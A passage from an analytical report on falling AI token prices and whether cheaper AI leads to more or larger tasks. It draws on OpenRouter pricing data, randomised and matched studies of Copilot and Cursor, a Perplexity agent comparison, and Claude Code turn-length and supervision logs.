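|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | × 13.8 | × 1.4 | −1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | × 5.6 | × 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Sol | None | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | |

The last two columns are rough because they assume the full discount applied from the first day. All three models had launched on 9 July, so some growth might have come without the discount, although Sol's nearly flat use suggests that the launch wasn't the main cause.

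Spending on both discounted models, Terra and Luna, rose, but that doesn't establish a Jevons effect for the market. Their share of all tokens on OpenRouter went from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain was matched by a drop in the share of other companies' models. But shares can fall without anyone switching, and token use at most of the other large developers rose during the discount. Without knowing how much those developers would have grown otherwise, we can't tell how much of the work done with Terra and Luna was new and how much moved from other models.

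After the discount ended, about 32% of the customers who had used Terra or Luna kept using them, and daily tokens were 1.38 times the level during the discount. OpenRouter attributes this mostly to "a few whales". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) lists the 30 July cuts as reductions in the standard price, so the old prices had not returned, and a customer who stayed with Luna was still paying 80% less than in early July.

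AWS recommends Luna for classification, content processing and customer service, and OpenAI says the new prices make "high-volume work" economical. If buyers followed this advice, most of the added use came from running more tasks. He et al. describe a similar mechanism, in which a lower price per token makes more work worth running. But OpenRouter counted tokens and customers, not tasks, so its figures can't confirm that the number of tasks grew.

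### Better models for the same money

Buyers can also respond to falling prices by choosing a better model. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, or around 32-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated a much slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. Part of the gap is probably because Demirer's team tracked the cheapest token from any model with a similar benchmark score, whereas Epoch AI estimated the cost of getting work done.

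During 2025, the average price that buyers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Meanwhile, the quality of the model behind the median token, measured by a combined benchmark index, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis explain the steady average by firms upgrading as prices fall, according to a passage from the 2026 journal version of their paper quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

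Individual releases fit this account. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add to total use instead. In the handoff model, a more reliable agent makes larger tasks worthwhile, so upgrading could lead to larger tasks. A firm could equally use the better model to reduce errors on the same small tasks, and its price per token would be the same in either case.

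Prices for cheaper models and flagships have since moved apart. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but finds no steady decline for flagships. That is less surprising because Du sorts models into these groups partly by price, so a flagship that gets cheap enough may no longer count as one. But list prices also show a wide gap. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, according to the venture investor Tunguz. By Willison's figures, the small models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.50, a hundredth of Fable 5's price.

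The average price per token on OpenRouter has probably fallen in 2026 as buyers moved to cheaper models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token dropped by about 60%. OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend, so its revenue per token should roughly track the price they pay. Forkast, citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models, many of them cheap, made up 46% of the tokens that American businesses used on OpenRouter by July.

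### Rising totals

*State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter's volume grew from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by late 2025. By June 2026 it was handling over 3 trillion a day (Asplund, 2026, *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*), or about 1,100 trillion a year. OpenRouter is still a small part of the industry. Demirer and co-authors cite a Microsoft figure that Azure alone processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025.

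Spending has grown too. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that buyers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. According to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to a reported annual rate of over $40 billion by August 2026, while the price of any given capability kept falling.

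Industry totals for AI spending combine buyers' response to lower prices with their response to better models and the spread of AI to new users. The rise in spending as prices fell looks like a very large Jevons effect, but it can't all be attributed to price. Elasticity describes how buyers respond when the same product gets cheaper. A firm that gives an agent a ten-hour job in 2026 that no agent could have done in 2024 at any price is responding to better models.

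Even a single company's total can be hard to interpret. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, wrote that by sending suitable prompts to cheaper models, it had in some cases kept costs roughly flat while its token use grew exponentially. Tunguz (2026) concludes that buyers reinvest their savings in more tokens per task. But Coinbase mentioned only total tokens, so it may have been running more tasks, larger tasks, or the same tasks with more computing. Costs may also have stayed flat because of a set budget.

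### Cost per task

A model can cost more per token but less per task, as GPT-5.2 did against o4-mini on FrontierMath. Tunguz calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67% more per token than Anthropic's Sonnet but needed 76% fewer tokens for the same result, so a task that cost $1 on Sonnet cost $0.40 on Opus. By contrast, The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* cites an OpenRouter analysis in which GPT-5.5 cost 49% to 92% more than its predecessor in real use, even though OpenAI had expected shorter answers to offset part of its higher price.

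The cost of a completed task also depends on how often the model succeeds. The legal AI company Harvey ran 100 legal tasks on an open model it had trained further, for $84, and on Claude Opus, for $954. The open model passed 15% of the tasks and Opus 14%, according to Tunguz. Each passed task cost about $5.60 with the open model and $68 with Opus. Most of the failed tasks would still need a person, whose time would probably cost more than either model.

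The Decoder points out that a buyer who pays a small fraction of the usual price per token can run the same job four or five times and still save money. These repeated runs multiply the tokens used per task without increasing the number or size of tasks. Some managers have also started to treat token use as a sign of productivity, which gives employees a reason to use more tokens even if they don't get more done.

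The token isn't a fixed unit either. Anand warns that Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which may produce about 35% more tokens from the same text. A buyer who switched to that model could therefore use more tokens without sending or receiving more text.

### Longer requests

The most direct evidence of task size in the OpenRouter data is the length of a request, meaning one call to a model. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, up to November 2025. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average output grew from about 150 to 400. The paper gives the period of prompt growth as the past year in one passage and as since early 2024 in another, so the speed of growth is uncertain.

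Programming drove most of the growth in prompt length. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short. Programming's share of all tokens also rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50%, and this shift alone could raise the average prompt length. If programming prompts had always averaged 20,000 tokens and all others 1,500, the shift would have raised the overall average from about 1,670 to 2,790 tokens. The longer outputs came mostly from reasoning tokens, which a model produces to work through a problem before it answers.

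Longer prompts also don't have to mean larger tasks, because an agent resends its earlier conversation every time it calls the model. Suppose an agent starts with b tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds a tokens to the conversation. Over n requests, the model reads:

$$\text{total prompt tokens} = nb + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

If the first request in a task has 2,000 prompt tokens (b) and each later request adds 500 (a), a task of 20 requests uses 135,000 prompt tokens, an average of 6,750 per request. About 91% of these are resent text that the model has already read. Providers usually charge much less for resent text that they have stored. In Willison's price table for Google's Gemini 4, stored text costs a twentieth of the normal input price. At that rate, the resent text would make up only about 35% of the input bill, so buyers' spending on long tasks rises less than their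 token counts do.

A large task may take hundreds of requests, and records of single requests don't show which ones belong together. Growth in size can therefore look like growth in number. Starting from the 20-request task, several quite different changes leave similar traces:

| Change | Requests | Prompt tokens per request | Total prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tasks | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
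| Each task takes twice as many requests | × 2 | × 1.7 | × 3.5 |
| Each task takes twice as many requests, but the agent cuts its conversation back to 2,000 tokens halfway | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| The agent attempts every task twice | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| A new tokenizer produces 35% more tokens | × 1 | × 1.35 | × 1.35 |

Token counts rise by the same amount whether agents do twice as many tasks, do tasks twice as long with a shortened history, or attempt every task twice. Longer prompts are better evidence of larger tasks if the model, tokenizer and kind of work stay the same, but the agent might still just be reading more files for the same job. Flat prompt lengths don't rule out larger tasks either, since an agent can keep its history short throughout a very long task.

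## What experiments and comparisons with a control group show

Researchers can separate an AI tool's effect from other changes over the same months, such as better models and new users, by using a control group of similar people or projects without it. For example, a team might go from 20 finished code changes a month to 30 after getting an agent, while similar teams without one go from 20 to 24. If the team's output would otherwise have grown as much as theirs, the agent accounts for six of the ten extra changes.

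This kind of comparison doesn't quite show what happens when AI work gets cheaper, because the groups differ in their access to a tool, not in the price they pay for it. Access makes some work cheaper, some easier to start and some possible for the first time, so nobody can calculate a price elasticity from the comparison.

Researchers also mostly count finished work, which may not match what people delegated. The firm with the booking program could delegate its fifty-hour rewrite as one task but ask for the code in 25 easy-to-review parts. Counting finished changes would then make one large task look like many. If the firm instead asked for ten small fixes and bundled them into one change, they would look like one larger task. A better experiment would offer randomly chosen users a lower price for the same model and record every instruction they gave. None of the studies below did this.

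Randomised trials that allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others can't show whether AI changes the size of tasks, because the tasks are fixed beforehand. Their results also depend on which tasks people submit. METR (2026) had selection problems of this kind in its trials with developers, and is considering shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay.

### Less time on email, but no more email

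*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, meeting and writing programs. It could summarise an email thread or draft a reply, but it wasn't an agent that carries out long jobs by itself.

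The table gives the estimated effect on workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had received a licence:

| Per week | Before | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −3.56 | −4.42 to −2.70 |
| Email threads answered | 13.56 | −0.24 | −0.83 to +0.35 |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.22 | +0.19 | −0.03 to +0.41 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.07 | −0.03 to +0.16 |

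Time on email per answered thread fell from about 52 minutes to 36, or 29%. Workers kept the time they saved, and the number of threads they answered hardly changed, so there was no Jevons effect. They gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email.

The result for documents is much less certain, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 21% rise. The number of documents that workers wrote with colleagues rose by about 9% across everyone offered a licence, from a low base of one every seven weeks. Microsoft's logs didn't include the content of emails or documents, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these also became longer.

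Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for why so little else changed. Workers may have had no use for more email, while in meetings and writing the time saved and the extra work roughly cancelled out. Or they may have been able to change only what they controlled. Workers can deal with their own email faster, but they need others' agreement to shorten a meeting or take charge of more documents. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because the kinds of meetings people attended barely changed. However, workers with more colleagues who had Copilot licences didn't change their habits significantly more than others. That isn't a strong test, since even in this group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

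### More code changes, or larger ones

The number and size of tasks are easier to measure in software development. Developers save a set of related edits as a commit and submit one or more commits for review as a pull request. If the reviewers accept the pull request, they merge it into the project.

The best randomised evidence on the number of tasks comes from an older kind of tool, which suggests code as the developer types. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) combined three trials with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

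The evidence on agents comes from comparisons without random assignment. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, after its agent became the default. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that these companies merged 39% more pull requests, based on a comparison of 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't. They didn't undo significantly more of their changes. According to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's own account of the study, the average number of lines edited and files touched per merged pull request stayed stable. The growth in finished work therefore came almost entirely from more pull requests rather than larger ones, though the control group of eight organisations was small.

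Changes of the same size could still come from larger requests or several small ones. A later Cursor study, which Melas-Kyriazi describes, looks at developers' messages instead.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*, found a different pattern on GitHub, where developers store and share code. They used settings files in the projects to identify 807 that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month after adoption, commits rose 55% and lines of added code rose 281%. In the second month, the increases were 14.5% and 48%. After that, neither was significantly higher than expected without Cursor.

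*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%.

Dividing the growth in lines by the growth in finished changes gives a rough measure of how much larger each change became:

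| | Number of changes | Lines per change | Share of growth due to size, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with Cursor's agent | × 1.39 | about × 1 | about 0% |
| GitHub projects, first month with Cursor | × 1.55 | × 2.5 | 67% |
| GitHub projects, second month with Cursor | × 1.15 | × 1.3 | 66% |
| GitHub developers with interactive agents | × 1.65 | × 5.1 | 76% |

The two GitHub studies suggest that most of the growth was in size, while the company study suggests that none of it was. Code review may explain part of the difference. Half of the GitHub projects that adopted Cursor had three contributors or fewer, so a developer could often add a large block of code without asking anyone. In a company, a colleague usually has to read each change, which encourages smaller changes when checking takes a lot of work.

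The GitHub figures probably also overstate the growth in size. Developers can add code to a project without a pull request, so some of the new lines may not come from the pull requests in the comparison. Lines of code are a poor substitute for human hours, too. If an agent writes 500 lines where a programmer would have written 100, the change is five times as long but the task is no larger.

Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to understand, rose by about 41% in the projects that adopted Cursor, and warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 30%. Both stayed high after the gain in output had disappeared. The estimates adjust for the amount of code in the project, so the rise in complexity isn't just a result of the projects getting bigger.

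He and colleagues also found that a 1% rise in complexity was associated with about 0.7% fewer added lines the next month. By that estimate, a 41% rise would reduce output by about a fifth, which could explain much of the fading gain. The gain may also have faded because developers lost interest in Cursor, since a settings file shows that somebody tried it but not that they kept using it. But the harm to quality was greater in projects where developers kept updating the file, so that harm does seem connected to use. The control projects may also have used other AI tools, in which case the comparison understates the effect of using Cursor compared with using no AI.

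### Why much more code leads to few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang also followed the code through to releases, the packaged versions that developers publish. They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. The last column of the table divides the growth in lines by the growth in each unit:

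| Unit | Growth in number | Growth in lines of code per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | × 17.3 | |
| Files changed | × 3.9 | × 4.4 |
| Commits | × 2.8 | × 6.2 |
| Pull requests | × 2.5 | × 6.9 |
| Projects worked on | × 1.5 | × 11.5 |
| Releases | × 1.3 | × 13.3 |

Whether AI has mainly increased the number or the size of finished pieces therefore depends on what counts as a piece. The number of pull requests has grown a lot, but there are only slightly more releases, each with far more code behind it.

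The researchers attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks between stages, such as code review. If an agent multiplies the supply of code by A and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage grows by:

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here θ measures how strongly that stage's output responds to more code, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. At a σ of 1, each stage would pass on a constant share of the growth, measured in logarithms. The pattern on GitHub fits a σ of about 0.25, which means that code is a poor replacement for effort. With an invented θ of 0.5, the next stage grows as follows:

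| Supply of code | Output if σ is 0.25 | Output if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.21 | × 1.41 |
| × 10 | × 1.26 | × 3.16 |
| Unlimited | × 1.26 | Unlimited |

At the lower elasticity, doubling the code gives most of the possible benefit, and all further increases in code together add only about 4% more output. An agent that also writes the pull request avoids some of these bottlenecks, so the same improvement in an agent can have a larger effect on releases if it comes later in the process.

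Adoption wasn't random in this study, and anything else that changed from one year to the next could affect the results. But adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and the estimate for autocomplete, a 36% rise in commits, is reasonably close to the 26% rise in completed tasks in the randomised trials. A more serious gap is that the study doesn't measure quality, so we can't tell whether a release with thirteen times as much code is much better than the one it replaced or only longer.

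The researchers also looked for signs of better or more useful software in four app marketplaces, this time without a control group. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. This suggests the extra code may not be valuable, although the marketplace data exclude software that companies write for their own use.

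Records from inside companies also show a limited effect on what gets finished. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton analysed about 17 million work tickets from 500 firms. They compared the same workers before and after their firm began using Copilot or Cursor, and adjusted for changes over time that affected all firms. The share of tickets that were for coding work AI can help with rose by one percentage point, from 54%. If the number of other tickets stayed the same, the number of these coding tickets rose by about 4%.

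Chen and Stratton sorted the tickets by type, not size, so this result is about the mix of work. In a related paper covering 100,000 engineers, they found faster coding but no significant increase in the number of features shipped, according to Jellyfish, which supplied the data. Firms chose when to adopt the tools, so other changes at the same time may have affected both results.

Jellyfish found that pull requests written with AI help contain 18% more code on average. Developers may use AI mainly for larger changes, though, so the difference doesn't show that AI made the changes larger.

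### The same request to a search tool and an agent

The most detailed comparison outside software is *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), which covers two products from the AI company Perplexity between February and May 2026. Search answers questions, while Computer is an agent that can also run code, create files and operate other software. PPC Land points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the data are the company's own.

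The researchers found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user had opened with a nearly identical request in Computer and in Search. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that a person would have needed 269 minutes to finish the job with Search and 36 minutes with Computer.

These times depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers assigned a number of minutes to each action the agent took, such as 15 minutes for writing a file by hand, and assumed that supervising Computer always takes ten minutes. The estimated time saved grows by about 2.4 minutes with each further step the agent takes, partly because the method adds human minutes for each step. A language model that saw only the request gave a similar average of 227 minutes, and its estimates also implied larger savings on longer jobs.

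Because the opening requests match, we can compare how much the jobs grew afterwards. The average Computer session had 5.3 user messages and the average Search session had 2.8. In 1,000 pairs where both sessions went beyond the first message, requests to add something to the finished result made up 14.2% of 8,414 follow-ups with Computer and 12.5% of 7,093 with Search. That is about 1.2 additions per session with Computer and 0.9 with Search, so jobs that started with matching requests grew somewhat larger with Computer. But users weren't assigned to a product at random, and some may have tried Search first and moved to Computer because they already wanted more done.

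To study what else people attempted, Yang and colleagues took one Search request and one Computer request from each of 5,000 users. They compared the requests with O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation:

| | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation-specific tasks per request | 2.38 | 3.81 |
| Requests that call for three or more fields of knowledge | 17% | 51% |
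| Requests that involve creating something new | 26% | 50% |

About 23% of Computer requests included at least one task that never appeared in the same users' Search requests. With broader categories of work, the share fell below 1%. People mostly delegated new steps within familiar kinds of work, such as producing a finished file as well as researching its contents. In a separate sample of 8,000 users, 59% of Computer requests fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search requests.

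Computer requests are clearly larger than Search requests, but this doesn't show that having Computer made people's tasks larger. The researchers' model predicts that people will send long tasks to the agent, which takes more effort to instruct and check but less effort per step, and keep using Search for short ones. If a user who once sent Search five small requests and five large ones now sends the large ones to Computer, the Computer requests will be much larger than the remaining Search requests, even though none of the ten has changed. The sample also left out Computer requests where the agent only looked things up, which widens the gap. To measure whether tasks grew, the researchers would need to compare all of a user's requests before and after the user got access to Computer.

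To compare the number of Search requests, the researchers matched people who started using Computer with people who didn't, based on their subscription, main search topic and earlier use of Search. Search use rose by about one request a day among those who started using Computer, relative to the matched group. Some of them may have started because they had more work to do, which would also increase their searches. Still, people who began delegating larger tasks to Computer seem to have made more small requests as well, and there is no sign that the agent replaced those requests.

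## What running-time logs show

Companies that sell or monitor coding agents can record how long an agent works before a person steps in. Their logs cover far more work than the studies with a control group, and the users chose their own tasks. But the logs measure time, and an agent can run longer without taking on a larger task.

### Longer turns at the top but not in the middle

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat starting in mid-January.

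The rise was smooth, with no sharp jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause. Heavy users may have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious work, while the product also improved. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the resulting change in the mix of users contributed to the later fall. People returning from the holidays may also have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

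New users alone could lower this figure, just as they can lower an average. Suppose existing users' turn lengths follow a lognormal curve (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes. If new users then add an equal number of turns, none of them long, the longest 0.1% of all turns are the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, and the 99.9th percentile drops to 34 minutes. The actual fall was smaller, to about 42 minutes.

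The number of Claude Code users doubled over those weeks and turns did not get longer, so nearly all the growth in running time must have come from more turns.

### How people supervise long runs

People who have used Claude Code more are less likely to approve its actions one by one. At the time of the study, the agent asked before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

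These figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start. They may also have had harder tasks, which would require more interruptions.

The pattern was similar among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models. About 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. One possible reason is that approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats both percentages as upper bounds.

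People also seem to check plans more carefully than individual steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for a single action but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Buyers who check plans instead of steps make fewer checks per task, so larger tasks take less effort to delegate.

In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automatic check replaces most of the prompts. After that date, high rates of automatic approval are therefore no longer good evidence that users have learned to trust the agent.

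### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance in METR's tests of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted more than about 42 minutes.

The researchers warn that these two figures aren't directly comparable. The five hours is human working time, from tests with no human help and no real consequences, while the 42 minutes is the agent's running time, which depends on the speed of the model and the user's computer. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns could already be near the limit that METR measured. At the same speed, the median turn would correspond to only about five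 minutes of human work, but many users may have had only small requests.

The argument also draws on data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This seems to be weak evidence of unused ability, because staff would also have intervened less as the agent improved if they had always given it as much freedom as it could handle.

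The smooth rise in the longest turns is better evidence, because it suggests that people let the same model run for longer as they got used to it. But users need time to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in models could also produce a gradual rise. The newsletter Latent Space links a rebound after the early-2026 dip to the release of Opus 4.6, which would mean that better models explain more of the change in turn length.

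Some of the supervision is probably necessary. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's research organisation, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. With fewer interventions, agents might have run for longer on those tasks and failed more of them.

### Other logs

Jellyfish Research analysed its customers' Claude Code data, with trends running from mid-March to late April 2026. It reported a median turn of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Jellyfish calls these turns sessions, but its formula measures turns, and it rounds even a turn of a few seconds up to a minute. Its median is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

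For Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes while people were starting to use the model, then settled near 90, within the older model's range. Jellyfish Research thinks the rise came from users exploring what the new model could do.

People were active for a much smaller share of the time in long turns. The share of turns with low supervision, where a person was active for at most 30% of the time, rose from 9% among the shortest 90% of turns to 83% among the longest 0.1%. Part of this rise would occur even if people spent the same amount of time on every instruction. One minute of a person's time is half the total when the agent works for one minute, but about 1% when it works for 94 minutes. Low supervision of long turns therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people take less care over them.

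The mix of finished work hardly changed with turn length. New features made up 22–25% of pull requests at every length, bug fixes 25–27% and reorganisation of existing code 11–14%. Long turns produced about 20 times as many commits and 11 times as many merged pull requests per turn as ordinary ones. But if ordinary turns average two minutes, the longest ones took at least 47 times as long, so they produced less per minute.

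Waiting may explain much of the difference. One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automatic tests and deployment to finish. Another only checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish Research concludes that agents often wait for other systems, based on a small sample of long runs and descriptions of the code they produced. Work on logins and permissions involved the least waiting.

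The newest large log, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), is public. It covers January to September 2026 and contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them.

| Log of Claude Code turns | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research | March to April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
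| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The differences between rows don't show a trend, because each log covers different people. Within the public log, the median stayed about the same and the longest turns fluctuated, which may be mostly noise because the sample is small. The log has about 229,000 user prompts. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of prompts as of sessions (69%), the longest one in a thousand of its turns number only about 160, or roughly four a week.

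Developers handed over more of the coding during this time. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The length of a typical turn doesn't reflect that change. One explanation is that people let the agent write everything but still direct it in small steps. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected or rejected the agent's work or reported a failure.

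These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In the February study, the agent asked more often than users interrupted, particularly on complex tasks. The two studies may count questions differently. The public log is also biased because it leaves out sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

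All three logs mainly cover people working interactively with an agent, so they can miss growth in jobs that run unattended. Factory, which sells a coding agent, reports that 60% of its ordinary sessions last under 15 minutes. Its "missions", in which the agent keeps working towards a goal, run for a median of about two hours. About 37% of missions take more than four hours and 14% more than a day, and the longest lasted around two weeks. If users move their largest jobs from sessions to missions, the longest sessions could get shorter even as those jobs grow.

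### Why running time is a poor measure of task size

A simple formula shows how running time can change when the task doesn't:

$$D = \frac{H}{vk} + W$$

Here D is the length of a turn, H is the time a person would need for the work, v is how many times faster than a person the agent works, k is the number of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) sharing the work equally, and W is time spent waiting for other systems. Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes working and 20 minutes waiting for tests. The same task could then appear in the logs in several ways:

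| Change | Longest turn | Total agent running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The model works 2.5 times as fast | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Two subagents share the work | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The tests take twice as long | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| The agent stops halfway to ask a question | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

A speed-up of 2.5 times is realistic, since Anthropic offered a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produced output 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) announced that fast mode would run on Opus 4.7 by default, along with a feature that keeps Claude working until a condition is met. The first change tends to shorten turns and the second to lengthen them. Subagents appeared in 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

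The longest turns rose from 25 to 45 minutes, but the tasks behind them may not have grown, because the extra 20 minutes could all have been waiting. If there was no waiting and agents also became 1.5 times as fast, the tasks grew 2.7-fold.

In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Blahunka (2026) timed an overnight run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model worked for only 26% of that time. Tests of the app's interface took 33%, and checks and video recordings in a simulated phone took another 33%. Two features each took 8.9 minutes of model time in the main building stage, but one took 64 minutes in total and the other 115, mainly because the second needed much longer repairs after review.

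The longest feature took 241 minutes, but it was a bundle of eight small items that took about 30 minutes each. The other ten features averaged 63 minutes. A separate agent acted as manager and started each feature when the last was done. If Blahunka gave the manager no further instructions that night, a log of turns would show a single 14.6-hour turn without distinguishing the 11 features in it.

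Running agents side by side can increase total agent running time without making any turn longer. Blahunka switched to building two features at once, made the testing more efficient, and completed twice as many features in the next run. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. A single agent working around the clock on weekdays would provide only three, so a ratio of 3.1 is hard to reach without running several agents at once. More of the organisation's researchers also now run four or more agents at a time. Outside the company, Johnston and colleagues found that over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

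### What the longest one in a thousand can show

A 99.9th percentile describes extreme turns, which an ordinary user may have occasionally, although critics have objected that it describes only extreme users. At about four turns per session, one turn in a thousand works out to one every 250 sessions if long turns are spread evenly. But a few heavy users could also account for most of them. The published percentiles don't distinguish between these cases, but results for the same users over time would.

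The top of the distribution is still a sensible place to look for larger tasks, since the median can miss them. How much the longest turns matter depends on their share of total running time. If turn lengths follow a lognormal curve with the October figures, a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 25 minutes, a thousand turns take about 1,430 minutes in total. That total would rise by 1.4% if only the single longest turn gained 20 minutes, and by about 12% if the longest ten all doubled. So the near-doubling that Anthropic measured could be a very small part of the growth in agent work or a noticeable one.

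The true share of long turns may be larger than this curve implies. In the public log, turns averaged 6.3 minutes after requests to write or change code and 3.5 minutes after requests to understand or test it. Both averages are far above the 20-second median for Claude Code, which suggests that a few long turns account for much of the running time.

Counting what the agent does avoids some of the problems with speed and waiting. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic found that a prompt from a novice at the task typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from differences in the tasks, the model and other factors. After adjusting for these, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% in all, compared with 140% before adjustment.

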